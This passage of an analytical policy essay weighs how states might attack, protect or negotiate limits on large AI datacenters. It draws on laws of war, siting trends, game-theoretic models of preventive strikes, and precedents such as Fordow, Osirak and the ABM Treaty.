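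Retaliation may also extend beyond remote places. If China destroyed a datacenter in the Utah desert, the United States could respond by attacking a Chinese port, power station or army base. The top of Hendrycks and colleagues' scale includes threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI. Even if remote siting keeps cities out of the first attack, only restraint by both governments can keep them out of later ones. McNamara tried to secure similar restraint by holding weapons in reserve, and the owner of a datacenter would also need some threat to secure it.

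### When does the law permit an attack on a datacenter?

The UN Charter prohibits a peacetime strike on a rival's AI project unless it is in self-defense or the Security Council authorizes it. A government that bombed a datacenter because of what it might produce in two years would have great difficulty justifying the strike as self-defense.

The law of armed conflict applies as well, whoever was in the right. It asks whether a particular target and method of attack are lawful. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these rules to Iran's strikes. It explains that an attacker may aim only at a "military objective", which must meet two tests:

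- The object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A datacenter that processes military intelligence or runs AI for military operations would clearly pass the first test, while one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not. The site itself must serve the military or be certain to do so later. It does not pass just because its owner has a contract with an army, or because it once trained a model that the military now runs elsewhere.

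The requirement of a definite military advantage is a problem for the kind of attack MAIM relies on. A datacenter that is training a weapon for an army would probably qualify as a military target. A private company's training run might one day give its government great power, but the advantage of stopping it could be too speculative to count as definite. When in doubt, an attacker must generally presume that a target is civilian. Iranian media said the strikes on Amazon were meant to "identify the role" of the datacenters in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. The law therefore prohibits many of the attacks that a state might be tempted to make on suspicion because they would do little harm.

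The rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Deaths caused by a hospital losing its computer systems count as harm if the attacker could foresee them. Inconvenience, such as trouble logging in to a bank account, does not count. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service counts when it causes no physical harm.

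Governments and lawyers also disagree about how to treat datacenters with both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel treat a building with any qualifying military use as a single military objective, so an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count them and, where feasible, choose a method that spares them, such as a cyberattack. The US position would therefore give less legal protection than the Red Cross's to the servers of American technology companies' customers.

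Commercial clouds already commonly serve both military and civilian customers. Amazon hosts the US military's Maven system, and Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. These examples don't show which buildings an enemy may attack, because cloud companies can spread one customer's work across several sites.

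Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the defending state, as far as feasible, to avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but customary law also obliges them to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control. States therefore have something close to a legal duty to build datacenters that serve an army away from cities.

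A military can meet that duty in several ways. South Korea built a separate datacenter for defense documents and operational plans, and Amazon makes self-contained modular datacenters for the US Defense Department. If separation isn't practical, a military can at least avoid datacenters that support hospitals or banks. Israel has argued that commercial clouds provide computing power that government datacenters cannot match, so full separation would put a military at a disadvantage. *Clouds of war* leaves open whether the duty requires strict physical separation.

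Keeping military datacenters away from cities and civilian customers makes civilians safer but also makes an attack easier to justify. A military datacenter in the desert with no civilian customers is a clear target, and an attack on it would seldom cause excessive civilian harm. If legality affects how other countries respond, the attacker would also face a milder response.

### Where companies are building

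Developers plan to put 67% of new American datacenters in rural areas, mainly because energy is cheaper there, according to the Modern War Institute. It lists an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, the 7.2-gigawatt campus in Montana and the Utah proposal. The planned capacities are far above the roughly one gigawatt of IT power at New Carlisle, but some of the projects may end up much smaller.

Local opposition also pushes developers toward places with fewer neighbors. Residents object to datacenters' use of water and electricity. Some counties have already imposed moratoriums on new datacenters, and Brookings reports that several states are considering them. Electricity now influences where datacenters go, much as range influenced where Minuteman missiles went, and developers may follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice without having deterrence in mind.

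However, they follow it unevenly. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and one of Microsoft's Fairwater sites is in Atlanta. The 67% figure counts facilities rather than computing capacity, and a rural site can still be a short drive from a large city. Datacenters that answer users' questions also benefit from being near people, because shorter distances mean faster responses. Training can happen almost anywhere, so training sites, which rivals would fear most, are also the easiest to move.

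Building away from cities can also put datacenters closer to an enemy. Cool weather and hydropower attract developers to the Nordic countries. Google is building an 840-megawatt campus in Norway, and construction in Finland has spread north into Lapland, which borders Russia. The Modern War Institute expects Russia to look for ways to threaten datacenters in the far north, particularly through hostile acts short of open war. Taiwan is putting new datacenters in the south, away from crowded Taipei. They could become another objective for a Chinese invasion force, which might want to capture the chips intact.

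The American interior is unusual in having cheap land, few people and great distance from foreign forces. Minuteman missile planners valued it for similar reasons.

### Datacenters in other countries

American developers can also build abroad, and several are doing so in the Gulf. Satellite images in July 2026 suggested that work on Stargate UAE was continuing despite the war, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In November 2025 the United States had approved enough chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to fill a 100-megawatt datacenter in each country. Only a first batch had reached G42 before July 14, when the United States lifted the export restrictions on the UAE. Iranian missiles again hit Amazon datacenters in Bahrain that month, after a ceasefire collapsed.

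The Gulf offers cheap energy, willing investors and fast construction. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt datacenter took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security's analysts estimate that the war has probably made returns lower in the UAE than in the United States. They assume a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing hardware, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. That premium would be $150 million a year for the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE.

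Building abroad can make an attack less risky for the attacker, even when the site is near a city. A Chinese strike on American chips in Abu Dhabi would be an attack on the UAE, but not on American soil, so the risk of nuclear retaliation would probably be lower. The United States might promise to defend the host country, which would make an attack riskier again but also commit American forces to another region. If the host is neutral in a war, an attack on its datacenters could draw it into the fighting.

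A rival might also stop work at a foreign site without violence. Brookings warns that host governments could gain leverage over American decisions, since they control the local laws and the companies cannot easily move. China might press Malaysia diplomatically to deny American companies access to their own computing in Johor, a fast-growing datacenter hub beside Singapore. This would be much safer than a missile strike, but it would also let a third country decide whether the project continued. A developer that feared this could keep its most advanced training at home.

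### Datacenters in orbit

The most remote datacenters would be in space, where an attack would kill nobody directly, but very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. In November 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. The Colossus 2 datacenter has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Google announced the same month that it would launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027.

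Heat is a serious obstacle to anything much larger, because a satellite has no air or water to carry it away. A panel at room temperature radiates roughly 750 watts per square meter, counting both faces, so radiating a gigawatt would take about 1.3 square kilometers of panels, not counting heat from the sun.

Orbital datacenters, if companies manage to build them, would be an extreme case of building away from cities. Satellites follow predictable paths, and several countries have destroyed their own satellites in tests. An attacker would not have to worry about killing many civilians, although the debris could damage other satellites, including the attacker's own.

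## How would a rival read protective construction, and would it strike first?

A rival that sees a datacenter being moved underground has to judge why the owner is doing it and whether to attack before the work is finished. The rival can wait if it thinks the owner is only afraid of drones, but if it suspects a bid for dominance, it may think it has to act before the chips are underground.

### Why a defensive measure can look like a threat

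*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that only want to keep what they have can still frighten each other, because many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Bars on a window protect a home without threatening anyone else, but the navy that protected Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever British leaders intended.

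The security dilemma nearly disappears if states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then recognize each other, and they get some warning when a neighbor starts buying the weapons it would need to attack. Fortifications are Jervis's most obvious example of a defensive measure because a fort cannot invade another country, and a buried datacenter is harmless by the same test.

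However, protection can also help an aggressor. Criminals wear bulletproof vests too, and Hitler built a line of forts, as France did. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications kept the French army out. The forts threatened nobody directly, but they made it safer for Germany to threaten its eastern neighbors.

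A buried datacenter could have a similar effect. Although the bunker can't move, the AI systems inside could design weapons or carry out cyberattacks anywhere in the world. Jervis warns that a state's security can become "a base from which it can exploit others". He thinks it is best if a state can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down. For AI, this might mean a country whose banks, power grid and government could survive an attack, but whose rivals could still attack its most advanced AI project.

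Protection can also make its owner calmer, because a state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs. A government whose chips are safe underground likewise has less reason to bomb a rival's chips in a crisis, which supports Mazarr's case for resilience.

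### Telling a shelter from a bid for dominance

Owners have several reasons unrelated to dominance for protecting a datacenter. The table compares what each reason would lead them to build.

| Reason for protection | What the owner would probably build | What the reason would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Netting, walls, guns and jammers | Halls under deep rock |
| Terrorists | Fences, vehicle barriers and guard posts | Halls under deep rock |
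| Theft of model weights | Locked rooms, isolated networks and tight controls on staff | Protection against large bombs |
| A regional war | Bunkers, backup sites and copies abroad | Underground space for a huge training cluster |
| A bid for dominance | Enough protected computing to finish the project under attack | Willingness to let rivals inspect it |

A datacenter's depth is one of the better clues to which attackers its owner has in mind. Many countries have to worry about drones, but few have bombs that can reach through tens of meters of rock. A rival with such bombs will suspect that the datacenter's owner is digging because of them. That suspicion could still be wrong. Lefdal's owners, for example, chose a former mine partly because it was cheap.

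A rival may also judge a site's purpose by its size. Jervis observes that states pay special attention to things a peaceful country would have no reason to build, such as a railway with no commercial value. In January 1939, when Mussolini said that Hitler was arming for defense, Neville Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A rival could similarly ask why a buried datacenter needs so much power. A 40-megawatt site might be enough to keep a government's cyber defenses running through a war, but a gigawatt site would be hard to explain as a backup.

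Secrecy is a weaker clue. Yandex is hiding the locations of its new datacenters because Ukraine bombed the old ones, and a developer that fears theft also has good reason to be secretive. Timing can make an innocent explanation more or less convincing. Emirati officials began to consider bunkers soon after Iran bombed datacenters in their country. The same plans would look much more suspicious if they followed a rival's warning about a particular training run.

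The datacenter's use would be the best evidence, but it is also the hardest to see. The owner's account doesn't help much. Fearon shows in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a rival learns nothing from a statement that has no downside for the state making it, because a state will say whatever gets it the best treatment. An owner seeking dominance would also say it was afraid of drones. A reassuring gesture is informative only if a hostile owner would be reluctant to make it, which might be true of admitting inspectors.

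How suspicious the digging looks also depends on how many harmless owners would dig. Suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a project is threatening. It believes that 80% of threatening projects would go underground but only 20% of harmless ones. When it sees the tunnels, its estimate should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If the rival believes that 60% of harmless projects would also go underground, its estimate rises only to about 36%. The attacks of 2026 have therefore reduced suspicion of bunkers much more in places that hostile drones can easily reach, such as Abu Dhabi, than in places like Indiana.

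An owner may not realize how its construction looks from abroad. Jervis argues that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others. A government that knows it is building underground to protect against drones may see a rival's alarm as a pretext, or even as evidence that the rival was already planning an attack.

### How much can a rival see?

A rival would make fewer mistakes if it could follow the AI project itself, but Jason Ross Arnold describes four problems with such monitoring in AI Frontiers. Counting chips and datacenters can mislead, because a better algorithm may matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model developed with far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the agencies would have to watch many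 frontier AI labs, some with several sites. Finally, spying causes tension, because agents who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

Arnold describes two errors the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence, and sabotage it. It might also miss a new model architecture that had put China ahead. He fears that the two governments could then reason their way into war. Each might conclude that its rival will attack if that rival thinks a breakthrough is near, that such an attack would mean defeat, and that it must therefore attack first.

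Burial would affect this reasoning in opposite ways. If a datacenter can survive an attack, its owner has less need to strike first, because being attacked no longer means defeat. But burial could hide some of the few things that outsiders can measure, such as cooling equipment. A datacenter under a mountain that used cold water from a fjord would have much less of this equipment in view.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals mainly have to notice an intelligence recursion, not follow every advance, and that they would probably have months or years to notice it. A comment under Wildeford's article, apparently from the MAIM paper's team, adds that a recursion would be "discernible".

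That narrows the task but doesn't necessarily make it easier, because chips doing automated research look the same from the outside as chips writing software for customers. A spy on the staff could tell the difference, but an owner careful enough to bury its chips would probably watch its staff closely too.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the long and ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. If she is right, moving chips underground would add to the danger even if the owner meant no harm, because construction would take years and the chips would end up hidden from rivals.

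### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Even a rival that understood the owner perfectly might attack. This is puzzling, because both sides usually lose by fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, that are disputing territory worth 100. Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, but the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, so Strongland can expect 64 from fighting and Weakville 16. Both would be better off with any peaceful split that gave Strongland between 64 and 84.

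Rival governments may still fail to agree because of what Fearon calls a commitment problem, where nothing can hold one side to the deal later. This can cause a war even if each government knows exactly what the other wants. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* applies the idea to a declining state facing a rising one. Both would prefer a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its future strength. But they know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant, so the declining state may fight while it still can.

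Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the change in power has to be. Let s be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and let w be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

s × (1 − w) > w

In the example w is 0.2, so Strongland prefers to fight now only if Weakville's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose it is about to rise from 20% to 60%. Weakville could then demand at least 48, leaving Strongland no more than 52, so Strongland would rather fight now for 64. If Weakville's chance will rise only to 40%, it can demand 32 and Strongland can keep 68, which is better than fighting.

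The formula may also explain why nuclear powers are so reluctant to fight preventive wars. The chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, so if a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to justify it. But a government might still bomb one datacenter if it thought it could do so without starting a war.

Sudden changes are more dangerous than gradual ones. Powell discusses a model in which states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight, but a large enough jump leads to war. An owner that moved all its chips into a mountain by a certain date would give its rival a good moment to attack, while one that put up netting one year and concrete walls the next might never do so.

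It also matters whether rivals can see the change coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) notes that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from economic growth. It finds that peace prevails when rivals can see that decision perfectly. According to Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, the state does not invest in that case because it knows that doing so would bring on a preventive war. If it can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. Rivals that expect this may attack without conclusive evidence. In 2003, for example, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that Iraq had already abandoned.

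A buried datacenter combines features of the two cases. Rivals can see the tunnels, so the threat of an attack should discourage the owner from digging them. But most of the shift in power would come from how the chips were used afterward, which rivals might never see, so they would have to judge the AI project largely by its construction site.

### The construction window

We can use the earlier model of a rival's decision to see when such a site is in danger. It assumes that an attack has an 80% chance of success (p), the loss at stake is 100 (L), an attack costs the rival 30 (C), and there is a 50% chance that the project is threatening (q). Striking at once is worth 10 and waiting for confirmation is worth 25, so the rival waits. This result assumes that a later attack would work as well as an immediate one.

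Now suppose the owner starts a bunker that will cut p to 0.2, and the rival will not learn whether the threat is real until the bunker is finished. At that point, attacking a confirmed threat would avert an average loss of only 20, less than the 30 the rival would lose by attacking. The rival would do nothing, so waiting is worth 0. Striking now is still worth 10, so the rival attacks during construction. If it does not, attacking the finished bunker on suspicion is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 − 30, or −20, so the owner is safe.

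A less suspicious rival would not strike. If q is 0.3, striking now is worth −6, and striking becomes worthwhile only when q exceeds 37.5%. In the earlier tunnel example, a rival that thought harmless owners seldom dig would be 63% sure of a threat and would attack. A rival that expected most harmless owners to dig would be 36% sure, just below the threshold, and would hold back.

The amount of protection also matters. In the next table, q is again 0.5 and confirmation always arrives after the work is done.

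| Chance that an attack succeeds after the work | Value of waiting | Value of striking now | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no protection) | 25 | 10 | Waits |
| 60% | 15 | 10 | Waits |
| 40% | 5 | 10 | Strikes during construction |
| 20% | 0 | 10 | Strikes during construction |

With these numbers, an owner can safely reduce the chance of a successful attack to 50%. Light hardening would probably leave a major power's missiles with a better than 50% chance of success. An owner could try to lower the chance further in stages, but a rival that saw where the program was heading would compare striking now with striking after the final stage, rather than the next one.

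The model leaves out the builder, which gains a great deal from a project that nobody can stop. If an owner that really is seeking dominance stays on the surface, the rival will confirm the threat and attack, and the project will have a 20% chance of surviving. If the owner digs and the rival attacks at once, the chance is still 20%. But if the rival hesitates until the bunker is finished, an attack will no longer be worthwhile to it. A hostile owner therefore has nothing to lose by digging except the cost of the bunker.

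A harmless owner has a lot to lose by building underground. If it stayed above ground, it would be safe once the rival learned it was harmless, but digging invites an attack before then. The threat of an early attack therefore deters harmless owners most, unless drones or other dangers give them a stronger reason to dig. The fewer harmless owners dig, the more reason a rival has to suspect those who do.

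The model also assumes that the rival has a target worth striking. If the owner is moving existing chips underground, the rival can attack the surface halls that still hold them. If the owner is building a new datacenter, a strike might hit only empty tunnels, which would delay the project and give the owner a strong reason to dig deeper. Hall estimates that an underground datacenter takes more than three years to build, which suggests that the rival would have time to deliberate.

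Waiting may be worse for the rival than it is in the model. Powell describes another cause of war, in which a state fights because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. A rival that expected to spend heavily on countermeasures for decades might attack an unfinished bunker even if it thought the project was probably harmless.

### What happened at Fordow and Osirak

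Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the closest thing to a real test. Iran built it in tunnels near Qom, under an estimated 80 to 90 meters of rock. Iran told international inspectors about the plant in September 2009, a few days before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it publicly. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years.

Iran said the plant was a backup that would keep enrichment going if someone bombed its other facilities. Obama called its size and configuration "inconsistent with a peaceful program". It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to produce material for roughly one bomb a year. Its depth, scale and secrecy all suggested a weapons purpose. Still, Iran's explanation was not absurd, because Israel had already bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

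In early 2012, as Iran was starting to enrich uranium under a mountain at Fordow, Israeli Defense Minister Ehud Barak warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity". He meant that Iran would soon have so much of its program under the mountain that an Israeli attack could not stop it. This is almost exactly the reasoning behind the construction window, yet Israel did not attack. The United States had 30,000-pound penetrating bombs that Israel lacked, and it urged Israel to give sanctions and diplomacy more time. Israel's own chance of success was falling, but it could still hope that the United States would act later.

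Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there the next year. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and American bombers then dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow.

A leaked early assessment by American intelligence estimated that the attack had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said the setback could be as long as two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described the damage as severe but thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran may have moved some of it before the attack, much as an AI developer might move copies of a model. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

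Fordow fits the simple model poorly. Israel did not attack while it had the chance, and the finished bunker protected the plant for more than 13 years, but not permanently. The United States used that time to study the site and improve its bombs. Burying a datacenter might also protect it for only some years, but an AI project might need only a few.

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a better fit. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel faced a deadline because an attack would soon do more harm, not because it would be less likely to succeed, but either kind of deadline encourages an early strike. A rival could face a similar deadline if hospitals and banks were about to start depending on a datacenter, even one with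 no underground construction.

Historians disagree about how close the reactor would have brought Iraq to a bomb. After losing the reactor, Iraq pursued a larger and more secret program to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A rival that bombed an exposed datacenter might also find the next one harder to detect.

States have left many other buried sites alone. The Soviet Union did not attack the American command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, while engineers were excavating it in the 1960s. The United States did not attack Soviet command bunkers or the tunnels where China hides missiles. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. They negotiated a visit instead of bombing the site, and in May 1999 an American team found empty tunnels.

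Attacking the American, Soviet or Chinese sites would have risked nuclear war, and attacking North Korea would have endangered Seoul. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 could do much less to the countries that attacked them. Fear of retaliation therefore explains these decisions better than the depth of the sites does. In the model, raising the penalty for attacking from 30 to 60 lowers the value of striking an unfinished bunker from 10 to −20. On this evidence, a half-built bunker in the Gulf would be in more danger than one in Indiana or Inner Mongolia.

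### Threats against the bunker and threats to protect it

A rival could try to stop a bunker by threatening to attack it during construction, as a commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford's article suggests. The commenter seems to have worked on the MAIM paper but may not be one of its three authors.

If Debs and Monteiro are right, this threat has a good chance of working, because excavation is hard to hide and the owner can stop before spending much. In a rough precedent from 1996, US Defense Secretary William Perry refused to rule out force against an underground site at Tarhuna, Libya, where American officials believed Libya was building a chemical weapons plant. Libya denied this. Work there seems to have stopped within about a year, though not necessarily because of the threat.

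A nuclear power would be harder to threaten, because it might assume its rival was bluffing. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere but made little difference, because German leaders knew Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

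The owner can also threaten all-out retaliation against anyone who attacks the project, which the commenter calls "effective hardening" and considers a plausible but destabilizing option. In the model, this threat increases the harm an attacker would expect to suffer instead of lowering the attack's chance of success. It requires no construction, so a rival has no unfinished bunker to attack.

An owner could also use such a threat to protect a real bunker while building it. With q at 0.5, attacking the unfinished site on suspicion stops being worthwhile once the rival's loss from attacking exceeds 40. That is much easier to achieve than the 80 needed to deter an attack on a surface datacenter that the rival knew to be threatening, so the owner might not need to threaten all-out war.

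The threat would be hard to make believable, because a president who promised nuclear retaliation for damage to an empty cavern might not be taken seriously. Mueller notes that governments can make limited threats more credible by committing themselves in public, or by placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. The second method conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who recommend keeping datacenters away from cities. The threat of retaliation is also a weak deterrent against covert sabotage, because the attacker may expect never to be identified.

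Reassurance is another way to make an early attack less attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that this would be very hard if adversaries were already convinced that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. It argues that they are more likely to be uncertain, and that reassurance could then keep them from becoming worried enough to attack.

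In the model, a rival's confidence that there is a threat would only have to fall from 50% to below 37.5%. A promise of restraint faces the commitment problem, though, because the United States could break it after gaining the advantage. The paper acknowledges that the hardest cases might require technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work.

### Would either country really attack?

So far only one side has had the option of attacking, but the United States and China could each sabotage the other. Root models this as a series of games, the simplest of which is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows its structure using invented payoffs, with the American payoff listed first.

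| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each get one point more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and get 2 points each, although they would each get 3 if neither did. Similarly, Root finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

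Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and preemptive strikes, which aim to land before an attack that seems imminent. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often deter cheating by punishing it.

An example from Fearon suggests why repetition might not help. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future punishment doesn't restrain them, because a dead man cannot punish anyone. A government that expected to lose the AI race permanently might think the same way.

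Protection could change that. Suppose both countries harden their datacenters, so that a lone saboteur gets 2.5 instead of 4 and its victim gets 2.5 instead of 1. Each country then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This is the simplest case for resilience, but it leaves out the possibility that one of the protected projects will produce something the other country cannot tolerate. Root finds that cooperation can also arise when the model includes dangers both countries share, such as AI systems that do not do what their developers intended.

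Analysts disagree about how likely a war over AI is. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and judge such a war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If so, the country that is behind may be in the most danger while it builds protected datacenters, because a leader that already had AGI might attack before its rival could catch up under that protection.

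*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more pessimistic, arguing that there is a significant risk of preemptive war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this, including that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But it also argues that they might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

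The Cuban missile crisis also involved a construction window. In October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites before the missiles were ready to fire. He blockaded the island instead. The Soviet Union removed the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

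## Could states agree to leave their datacenters exposed?

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments reach "formal understandings" against fortifying the largest datacenters before a crisis starts, because even a rumor of a bunker could frighten a rival. They do not draft any terms, but they cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as a precedent. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles.

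### How the ABM Treaty worked

Each country could defend two areas with a radius of 150 kilometers, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but closed it in early 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

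Other rules made it harder to prepare a larger defense in disguise. Neither country could put interceptors on ships, aircraft, satellites or mobile launchers. Both could build as many ordinary air defenses as they liked but could not upgrade them to stop long-range ballistic missiles, as the State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they were of little use for defending the interior. According to Nitze and Timbie's 1988 State Department memo, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the negotiators singled out large radars because these took longest to build. A country that wanted a nationwide defense would have had to start building its radars years in advance, in full view of satellites.

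The treaty relied on each country's own satellites and other intelligence instead of inspectors. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up earlier arms control. It therefore helped that the most important items were visible from space.

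Neither side had much to give up, which also helped. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger originally wanted a missile defense to protect the Minuteman silos and guard against small attacks, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. But many in Congress doubted the system, as did Nixon's own scientific advisers and engineers at Bell Laboratories. The treaty let Moscow keep the defenses it had already deployed and made Washington abandon one complex it had started building in Montana.

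The main dispute was over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory, which suggested preparations for a nationwide defense, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Moscow said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Its actual purpose was early warning, and Soviet planners put it inland because building in the far north would have been harder and more expensive, as Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The Soviet foreign minister admitted "a clear violation" in October 1989, and crews began dismantling the radar the following spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

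A 30-story building was impossible to hide, but satellites could not show why it was there, so a decision to save money caused years of suspicion. A developer that put its chips in an old mine because the mine was cheap might cause similar suspicion.

The ABM Treaty ended because one party wanted protection from countries outside it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, saying the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notice, which does not accuse Russia of cheating. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that President Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia.

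### What a datacenter agreement would have to define

A similar agreement for datacenters would need at least four limits. The table suggests how a rival could check each one.

| Possible limit | Satellites | Power and heat data | Inspectors | What might escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large computing halls under deep rock | Tunnel entrances, heaps of rock | Heat from vents | Thickness of the roof, hidden rooms | Halls in existing mines |
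| Defenses against drones but few against missiles | Radars, fixed launchers | Little | Type and number of interceptors | Mobile batteries stored elsewhere |
| Owners declare every large site | Size of the cooling plant | Whether power use fits the declaration | Number of chips | Sites disguised as factories |
| No large clusters elsewhere | Unexplained cooling plants | Heavy use day and night | Suspicious buildings | Small sites, or sites with their own generators |

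Digging new underground halls for a very large datacenter would be hard to hide. At Lefdal's density, a site with Abilene's power would need about 500,000 square meters of floor. If the halls were 6 meters high, the owner would have to dig out 3 million cubic meters of solid rock, which would take up about 4.5 million cubic meters once broken. Trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each would make 300,000 trips, or about 270 a day for three years. Denser racks could make the excavation several times smaller, and using an existing mine could avoid most of it.

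The limit would also have to cover empty underground halls. Excavation is probably the slowest part of building a buried datacenter, much as the radar was the slowest part of building a missile defense. A country that had already dug its halls could withdraw from the agreement and install chips long before a rival could respond. Nitze and Timbie faced this problem with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. They wanted the Soviets to destroy both the antennas and the buildings that held them, so that nothing left on the site would speed up building another radar. A country that broke a datacenter agreement might have to fill in its tunnels.

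Inspectors could help most while a site is under construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already visits unfinished nuclear plants to check for hidden rooms and piping, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same at datacenters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds geophysical sensing, which governments already use to detect underground construction.

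Limits on air defense would be easier to break, because some mobile launchers work against both drones and missiles. Negotiators could require all launchers near a datacenter to stay in fixed, declared positions, but a government could still bring in more.

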